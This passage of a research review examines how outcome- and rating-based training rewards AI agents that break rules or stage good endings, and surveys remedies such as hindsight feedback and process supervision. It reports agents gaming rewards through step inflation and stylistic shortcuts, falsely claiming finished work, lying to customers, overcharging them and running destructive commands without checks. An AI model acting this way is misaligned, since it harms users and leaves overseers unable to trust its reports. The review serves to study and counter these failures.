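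Even when disasters appear in training, the policy may not learn to avoid them. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 office and business tasks. Every request is harmless, but in about 12% of episodes there is a hidden hazard, and acting without checking first will probably cause irreversible damage. Each check slightly reduces the reward. The researchers trained three small open models with GRPO, a common method that runs the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average.

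| Model | Harm before training | Harm after training | Harm after training with penalties eight times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% |

The percentages are shares of the episodes that contained a hazard. The models had little room to get worse on SafeTask, but Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 31.2% to 86.3% on a second benchmark.

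Acting without a check earned more on average under the rewards the researchers had chosen. Rarity in the sample doesn't explain the results, because the researchers showed the models a hazard in 40% of training episodes and then reduced the weight of those episodes to match the real rate. Dong and colleagues argue that users dislike rare disasters more than an average reflects. The penalty may also have been too small, but GRPO makes that hard to fix because it rescales the rewards within each group. If one attempt in a group of 16 ends in disaster and the rest score about the same, the disaster's rescaled score is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 50 units or 5,000.

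### Successes that broke the rules

Harm that nobody counts can still be common. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such harm in the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench. Both versions score an episode mainly by the final state of the database. Cao and colleagues call an episode a *corrupt success* if it passes this test but the agent violated a required procedure along the way. Advani points out that no episode can be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a false success has failed the benchmark's test.

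The researchers ran three models four times on each task. GPT-5 then read each transcript along with the company's policy and the details of the task, and checked six things:

- whether the agent's actions followed the policy;
- whether it described the policy correctly;
- whether it did what it said it had done;
- whether it reported data correctly;
- whether it respected the customer's wishes;
- whether it answered the customer's questions.

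An episode had to pass all six to count as a clean success.

| Model and service | Success rate | Clean success rate | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

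In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on ordinary success but trailed it on clean success, so a developer who chose by outcome would have picked the model that broke more rules.

Many of the violations were false statements. GPT-5 looked up a customer who claimed to be a Gold member, found that she was a regular member, and still described her as Gold when it transferred her to a human agent. Kimi booked the right flights but told the customer that one left at 5 pm instead of 11 pm. Kimi also switched to another payment method without asking. Mistral charged $209 to a customer who had agreed to $69.

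The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes that GPT-5 had flagged in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Because they read only flagged episodes, their review doesn't show how many violations GPT-5 missed, including its own. The six checks also give a careless remark about baggage rules the same weight as an unauthorised cancellation, so not all of the 78% counted as corrupt were necessarily harmful. Cao and colleagues tested finished models and didn't train any, so their results don't show how the models came to behave this way. But if a developer used the benchmark's score as a reward, every one of these episodes would earn full credit.

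Some of these harms are "on the path" only because the benchmark defines the outcome narrowly. For the customer who arrives at the airport six hours early, the wrong departure time is part of the outcome. A survey of customers after their flights could reveal the error, which doesn't show up in a database check.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Before agents were common, researchers had compared training on outcomes with training on steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on school mathematics, using a 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome feedback, they repeatedly trained the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer, whatever the reasoning. For process feedback, they trained it to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

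| | Outcome feedback | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Faulty reasoning among correct answers | 19.8% | 11.4% |

In one problem, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly calculated 6 masks a day, but then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" before multiplying by 2 to get the right answer, 12. A grader who saw only the 12 would have no reason to object, even though the explanation would teach a student little.

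The difference in reasoning is less certain than it looks. The error rate was 7.9% for outcome feedback and 4.8% for process feedback when both annotators had to find a mistake, but 31.7% and 18.0% when one was enough. The two models' training material also differed, since only one was trained on human solutions. Adding outcome training to the model trained on human solutions reduced wrong answers from 22.3% to 20.2%, while faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which could be chance. I find this comparison more informative, and it suggests that outcome training did little damage to reasoning that was already sound.

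A reward model trained only on final answers matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the correctness of the final answers only 77% of the time, perhaps because recognising a sound step is easier than solving the whole problem. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics probably understates the risk of judging only outcomes, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other kinds of work, bad behaviour can help to produce a good result.

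*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports that warning. Models rewarded only for correctly judging whether an attempt succeeded also became better at locating its first mistake, but they improved less on agent tasks than on mathematics. An agent often fails because it left something out or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no obviously wrong step to find.

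### What outcome training does to agents

The effect of outcome training is much larger when a shortcut helps an agent to succeed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares an untrained model with two trained copies. One copy earned reward only for the task, while the other lost reward whenever it broke a rule. All three reached the minimum goal in every attempt, so a developer who tracked only that measure would have seen no difference between them. When their permissions were restricted, the untrained model finished without a violation in 72.9% of attempts. Training on task reward alone cut this rate to 25.0%, even though the model had been told the rules, and training with the deduction raised it to 91.7%.

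In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained a small model on TerminalBench, where agents work through a computer's command line, and measured its destructive commands, such as deleting whole folders or databases. The model averaged 3.71 violations per episode when trained with outcome rewards alone, and 0.66 when trained with an added penalty for each violation. The two versions solved similar shares of the tasks, 12.2% and 9.7%, so an evaluator who saw only the outcomes could barely distinguish them. With so few successes, the experiment can't show whether a capable agent would behave the same way. In simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, where agents did learn to succeed, those trained only on outcomes still broke rules in nearly every episode.

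One cause is that a whole run often shares a single score, which can reinforce bad steps as well as false reports. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, gives invalid tool calls, pointless repetition and unnecessary recovery attempts as examples of such bad steps. Such scoring also favors shortcuts that raise the success rate, which may be why task reward did so much damage in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*.

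### The case for judging by results

An agent can imitate diligence more easily than it can fake a result that someone checks properly. Greenblatt's agents falsely confirmed checklists, and long sequences of actions swayed Advani's model judges. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained to score reasoning steps can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. According to Li and Shi, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 gave up on such models because they thought policies would inevitably hack them. Even Baron and Hershey accept that judging by outcomes can be appropriate, especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew.

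Results also take less work to grade. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, points out that graders only have to check the final answer, usually against a clear standard, whereas people disagree about the quality of intermediate steps.

Rewarding steps can lead an agent away from the goal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that a policy with the highest total step reward is guaranteed to produce the best outcome only if step rewards and outcomes agree on which actions are best. If an agent earns a point for every file it reads and nothing for fixing the bug, its best policy is to keep reading. When Li and Shi removed the reward for the result and kept only the penalties, in every run the agents stopped completing tasks, since they could avoid breaking rules by doing nothing.

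An evaluator who insists on the expected steps may also penalize a better route. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide for developers of coding agents, warns that a model may take "an unexpected but entirely correct path" and advises against enforcing a rigid sequence of tool calls. *Agent Evals Are Living System Tests*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes a flight-booking test that Claude Opus 4.5 failed under the test's criteria because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The airline might not agree that this was good service.

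Outcome checks can be just as rigid. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a customer's ticket, then offered her a new booking that the policy allowed. She accepted, and GPT-5 received full marks only because the simulation ended before it could make the booking. The benchmark would have treated any change to the database as a failure.

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when the measure of success is both reliable and complete. A computer-checked proof meets both conditions, since finding it in a strange way harms nobody. Customer service could come closer to meeting them if graders counted what the agent told the customer as part of the result. The unchecked deletion is harder to fix this way. In 999 uses out of 1,000, the disk ends up the same as if the agent had checked first, so even a grader who inspected the result perfectly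 would find nothing wrong.

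## What would remove the incentive?

Remedies for staging can change what evaluators see, how they judge, or how training uses their ratings. Researchers designed most of them for other problems and don't seem to have tested them against real peak-end ratings.

### Showing evaluators more of the episode

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) had evaluators compare two short videos of an agent. The videos looped side by side with no time limit, so people could watch the middle as often as the ending. The researchers hoped this simple precaution would "partially mitigate" the peak-end effect, but no comparison group saw each video only once, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

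Looping should help if the bias comes from forgetting. It should help less if people take a shortcut when they combine what they have seen, as Healy and Lenz's participants did until they saw total growth. An evaluator of a coding agent might need a tally of errors or wasted minutes for the whole session. Repeated viewing is also less practical for long sessions. Watching a ten-second clip three times takes half a minute, but reading a two-hour session three times takes most of a working day.

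A grader can check an agent's work report against the record of its actions. Suppose a claim of completion earns 1 point if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader catches it as false, while an honest admission of partial work earns 0.4. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra caught 59.7% of unfaithful claims without guidance, so a false claim would earn 0.403 points on average, slightly more than honesty. With guidance it caught 87.0%, which would lower the average to 0.13. Rewarding honest admissions more, as OpenAI did after o3, also weakens the incentive to make false claims.

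But training would favour whichever false claims the grader tends to miss, so the detection rate would probably fall as the policy learned. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a related safeguard for code generation, in which the reward for good reasoning depends on how the program performs when it runs. A grader of work reports could similarly credit a clear summary only if the record supports it.

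### Waiting for the consequences

Someone who rates a conversation before acting on its advice can only rate the outcome they expect, and the chatbot influences that expectation. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating given after the evaluator has seen the consequences. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it with chatbots that advised customers on products, restaurants and online courses.

In the shopping task, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, though some were unspecified. The customer had to ask about the features, then bought one product or none. Buying nothing had a true utility of 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement had a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price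 paid. Paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable option was $1,000 therefore scored 0.67.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 11,000 comparisons for each task. It judged the service either before learning how the purchase turned out (immediate feedback) or after simulating the outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution (hindsight feedback). The researchers then trained chatbots on each kind of comparison, using either PPO, which optimises against a reward model, or DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons.

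| Training of Llama-2-7B | Customer rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. They still gave almost perfect ratings. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two of the three televisions had 8K resolution. None of them did, and the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said so.

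Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO on the simulated customers' comparisons. Participants chose what to ask, read the chatbot's prepared answers, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

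| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected ratings only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The study is good evidence that such ratings can hide a large difference in outcomes, although neither chatbot learned from real people's ratings. The study also gave no new information to people who bought nothing. A chatbot that wrongly told customers that no product suited them could therefore avoid a bad rating even if they rated it in hindsight.

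### What the simulator has to know

Hindsight simulation works because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. If the chatbot exaggerates, the customer expects a better television, but the simulated television stays the same. The simulator can make mistakes as long as the chatbot can't influence them. With Llama-2-7B itself as the simulator instead of a 70-billion-parameter model, the PPO-trained chatbot's true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

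A shop is easy to simulate because a list of features is enough to determine whether the customer got the right product. For a coding agent, the simulator might have to predict which faults users will discover over the next six months. If it learned about the software partly from the agent's own report, a misleading report could also make the simulated future look better. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages will need more adaptive simulations.

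Their theory also shows how far ahead an evaluator has to look. Suppose each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, later steps can change the comparison by at most $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the largest possible difference in utility. After 50 steps, this limit is only 0.5% with γ = 0.9, but 60% with γ = 0.99. A short simulation would therefore miss slow harms, such as the damage from skipping transplant medication.

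Hindsight feedback also encourages evaluators to judge decisions by their outcomes. An agent that deletes files without checking whether anyone needs them would get full marks in most simulated futures. A simulator could reduce this problem by running the same decision thousands of times and showing the evaluator the average result, but only if it gives rare disasters roughly the right probability.

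### Teaching people to judge differently

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people judge more as the training formula assumes. Their participants learned what each event in a delivery game was worth, then compared paths taken by a vehicle. The researchers tried to move some groups towards judging by summed reward and others towards judging by regret, in three ways:

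- They displayed each path's total reward or regret, with about 40 people in each group.
- They taught people to calculate one of these figures and gave them practice with feedback, with 10 people in each group.
- They changed only the question, with 9 people in each group.

The displayed figures and the training both moved people's choices significantly towards the intended formula. But displaying the figures requires knowing the true reward, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need the ratings. Rewording the question takes almost no effort but had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards summed reward. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them towards regret, but not significantly.

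In practice, raters would have to learn a method on one task and apply it to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained participants on the delivery game, then had them judge a spaceship game. Those taught to sum rewards still did so more than an untrained group, but those taught to judge by regret followed it no more closely than that group. The researchers suspect that the regret training tired participants out. The untrained group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

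Closer agreement with the formula didn't always produce a better agent. In the original game, reward models fitted to the choices of people trained to sum rewards did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying rewards from such choices. They didn't measure whether any of their methods reduced the weight people gave to peaks or endings.

Asking evaluators to rate an agent's result and its decision separately might help with outcome bias. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that judging by summed reward shows that winning a lottery is better than losing, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. If an evaluator likes the result but not the decision, the agent may have been lucky.

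*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found that people's preferences also depend on how capable they think an agent is, and that simple priming can change them. Someone who trusts a car to drive perfectly may prefer a short route along a cliff to a safe detour, and a clumsy car trained on that preference could go over the edge. Similarly, an evaluator who overrates a coding agent may treat an unfinished job with a confident plan as nearly done. Showing evaluators the agent's failure rate on similar jobs could correct this.

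### Asking for reasons

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method where people also tag the reasons for their choices, such as a safe distance from obstacles or a smoother path. The researchers collected 350 comparisons of a simulated off-road robot and trained reward models to predict both the choices and the reasons. They then trained robots on the task reward plus the learned human reward, and had three people judge pairs of runs without knowing which robot was which.

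| What the reward model was trained with | Preferred by judges, human reward weighted 0.1 | Preferred by judges, human reward weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and a penalty on large or abrupt rewards | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Choices with reasons worked much better than choices alone. But the mathematical penalty did at least as well without reasons, and it needs no extra labelling, so collecting reasons may not be worthwhile. Reasons are also unlikely to remove a peak-end bias, because evaluators rely on the same memory for the reason as for the choice. An evaluator who remembers mainly a smooth finish may tag the whole run as smooth. Asking evaluators to mark when the robot moved smoothly would make this error easier to notice.

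### Working backwards from biased ratings

If developers knew how evaluators weight different moments, they could let evaluators judge naturally and correct for the bias afterwards. They would write that weighting as a rule, such as the peak-end formula from the effort model, and find the step values that best predict the ratings under it. They would then train the policy on the unweighted sum of those values.

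Ratings alone often can't show whether an evaluator overweights the ending or the ending really matters more. In the robot arm example, the evaluator gives placing the part four times the weight of each other step. She may believe that all three steps matter equally but give extra weight to the last one, or placing may really be four times as important. Her ratings would be the same in either case for every possible episode, so collecting more of them can't show which explanation is right.

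But the two explanations call for different behaviour. If the steps matter equally, the arm should divide its effort evenly, and if placing matters four times as much, it should put most of its effort there. Choosing the wrong explanation loses 18% of the achievable value in either case, so an unnecessary correction does as much harm here as a missing one.

Developers need other evidence to tell whether placing gets extra weight because it matters more or because it comes last. They could let the arm repeat its cycle and cut the clips so that each step sometimes comes last. If the extra weight stayed with placing, that would suggest placing matters more, and if it moved to whichever step came last, position would be the cause. But Knox and colleagues found that people also value the state in which a clip ends, so some of the last step's extra weight is legitimate. The test also won't work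 for the many tasks whose steps can't be rearranged.

A bias towards peaks is easier to detect. In the earlier flourish example, an evaluator who rated only the best step gave nothing extra for a second flourish. Adding up fixed step values can't produce this pattern, because the second flourish would add as much as the first. Even so, the evaluator may sincerely think a second flourish is worth less.

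Even a developer who knows the rule can't recover information that the ratings don't contain, so the correction works worst when the bias is strongest. In the ten-step effort model at w = 0.5, quality in the last step has 11 times as much influence on the rating as quality in a middle step. If the ratings are equally noisy, a developer would need 121 times as many to estimate a middle step's value as precisely as the last step's. At w = 1, a bad step that is neither the peak nor the end has no effect on the rating, so no formula can recover its value.

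### Trusting suspicious choices less

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, avoid modelling each bias in detail. They ask a language model how likely it is that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, then give suspicious choices less influence on the reward model. In the standard preference formula, they multiply the difference between the two responses' rewards by

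$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

where D is the estimated probability of bias. The constants θ and k set where trust begins to fall and how sharply. Standard training uses the same β for every choice.

Suppose k = 10 and θ = 0.5, and three people choose a biased answer while one chooses the correct answer. If the judge gives each biased choice D = 0.9 and the correct one D = 0.1, β is 0.018 for each biased choice and 0.982 for the correct one. At the start of training, the correct choice has about 18 times as much influence on the reward model as the other three combined. If the judge can't distinguish the biased choices from the correct one, the three biased choices outweigh it.

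Horter and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, with simulated evaluators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training with a fixed β, a small model chose the correct answer about 1.7% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With the adjusted β, its accuracy was 67.6%. The method still helped when biased choices outnumbered correct ones by five to one, but accuracy fell to 53.5%.

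The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four types on which it was close to guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias for calibration.

Peak-end bias may be hard for such a judge to detect. A reasoning error is often visible in the chosen answer, but preferring an episode that ends well is a mistake only if the other episode was better overall. To check that, the judge would have to read and weigh both episodes, and Advani's model judges did badly at a simpler version of that task. If the judge also gave good endings too much weight, it would rate the biased choices as the most reliable.

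Horter and colleagues also raise the ethical objection that it is paternalistic for a model to decide that people don't really want what they chose. They answer that their method intervenes only where psychologists have long documented that people choose less rationally. That defence is weaker for endings, since people sometimes have good reasons to care about them.

### Repairing a faulty reward

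*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction to a reward function that a person wrote. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the current reward and compare its episodes with those of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. If a comparison contradicts the original reward, the method mainly lowers the reward for the losing episode's steps. If the comparison and the original reward agree, the method tries to keep the reward unchanged, though it enforces this less strongly in later rounds.

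In four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, the repaired rewards produced agents that matched or outperformed those of every rival method by the end of the experiments. In another of the tasks, a robot had to water tomatoes but could make dry ones look watered by standing at a sprinkler, and the original reward was based on how they looked. The comparisons revealed the error because a program made them using the true reward, so they always reflected which tomatoes were dry.

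A person who saw what the robot saw might prefer the episode in which every tomato looked watered. An evaluator with a peak-end bias might likewise prefer a staged episode to a steady one. Her choice would agree with the faulty reward, so the method would preserve the error instead of correcting it. The researchers compare whole episodes partly because models of human preferences can misdescribe how people judge short clips, but comparing whole episodes also gives a peak-end bias the most influence.

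The method's main advantage is that it needs relatively few comparisons and concentrates them on the policy currently exploiting the reward. A developer could afford to have people check that policy's episodes step by step, which would be too expensive for a whole training set. But even accurate rewards might not remove the incentive, because Veselý and colleagues found that some learning algorithms themselves overvalue peaks.

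### Rating every step

*Process supervision* gives feedback on each step instead of one score for the whole episode. In the effort model, adding up separate, equally weighted ratings of the ten steps sets w to zero, so the best policy spreads its effort evenly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) with showing that process supervision can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning.

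Feedback on individual steps has since become more important for agents. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) explains that as tasks get longer, a single reward at the end gives less and noisier information about each step. Newer methods therefore score how promising an agent's steps are and how much progress they make, or grade software work against a rubric. According to *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), large-scale experiments indicate that feedback on steps is essential for long agent tasks.

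Rating every step is laborious, since a session of 100 steps needs 100 ratings. *PREFAB* (2026) uses the peak-end rule to reduce the work of people who annotate their own emotions. That may suit a study of emotions, but concentrating ratings on the peaks when training an agent would recreate the incentive to neglect everything else. Rating one randomly chosen step per session would be safer. The expected score equals the average quality of all the steps, so spreading effort evenly remains the best policy, although each score is noisy and the evaluator still has to understand the context.

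Software can also estimate a step's value by continuing the task from that point many times and counting the successes. For a 100-step episode, 16 continuations from each step would require 1,600 further runs. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes such estimates as unreliable for agents and infeasible on long, complex tasks. This method also scores each step by its outcome, so skipping a safety check would still score well if it rarely caused harm.

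Many systems therefore use a *process reward model*, which learns to score steps. Researchers can now test how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents by comparing their judgments with human labels, as in *AgentProcessBench* (2026). But a policy can exploit a model that scores steps just as it can one that scores episodes. In *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), policies trained with such models on competition mathematics earned rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. Stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward.

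The way a developer combines the scores creates further incentives. Suppose a solution has three sound steps and one mistake, and its score is the share of correct steps. Splitting each sound step into ten trivial ones raises the score from 75% to 97% without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports this behaviour and calls it step inflation. Dividing the reward by the number of steps led the models to put whole solutions into a single step instead. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned reward for critiques resembling human ones learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

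When evaluators rate each step, an agent that can no longer gain from a good final message can still gain from making every step look careful. For example, it might write that it checked every function that calls the one it changed, when it searched only one folder. An evaluator who rates the step by that sentence makes the same mistake as a user who rates a session by its final report. She needs to see the search results as well as the agent's description.

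*MONA* (2025) trains the agent to optimise only the reward for its current step and an overseer's estimate of how much that step improves its future prospects. An early step earns nothing from a high rating later in the episode, so the agent has no reason to save effort for the ending. In the effort model, it might instead spend all its effort on the first step, unless the overseer recognised this as wasteful. The researchers accept that the agent may still exploit the reward for a single step, but they consider this easier to address.

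The method depends on the overseer's foresight, but foresight misled the customers in the shopping experiment. Developers could show overseers how their past approvals turned out and still train the policy only on the overseers' judgment of each step. The overseers would learn from the consequences, but the policy would get no direct reward for making an episode end well.
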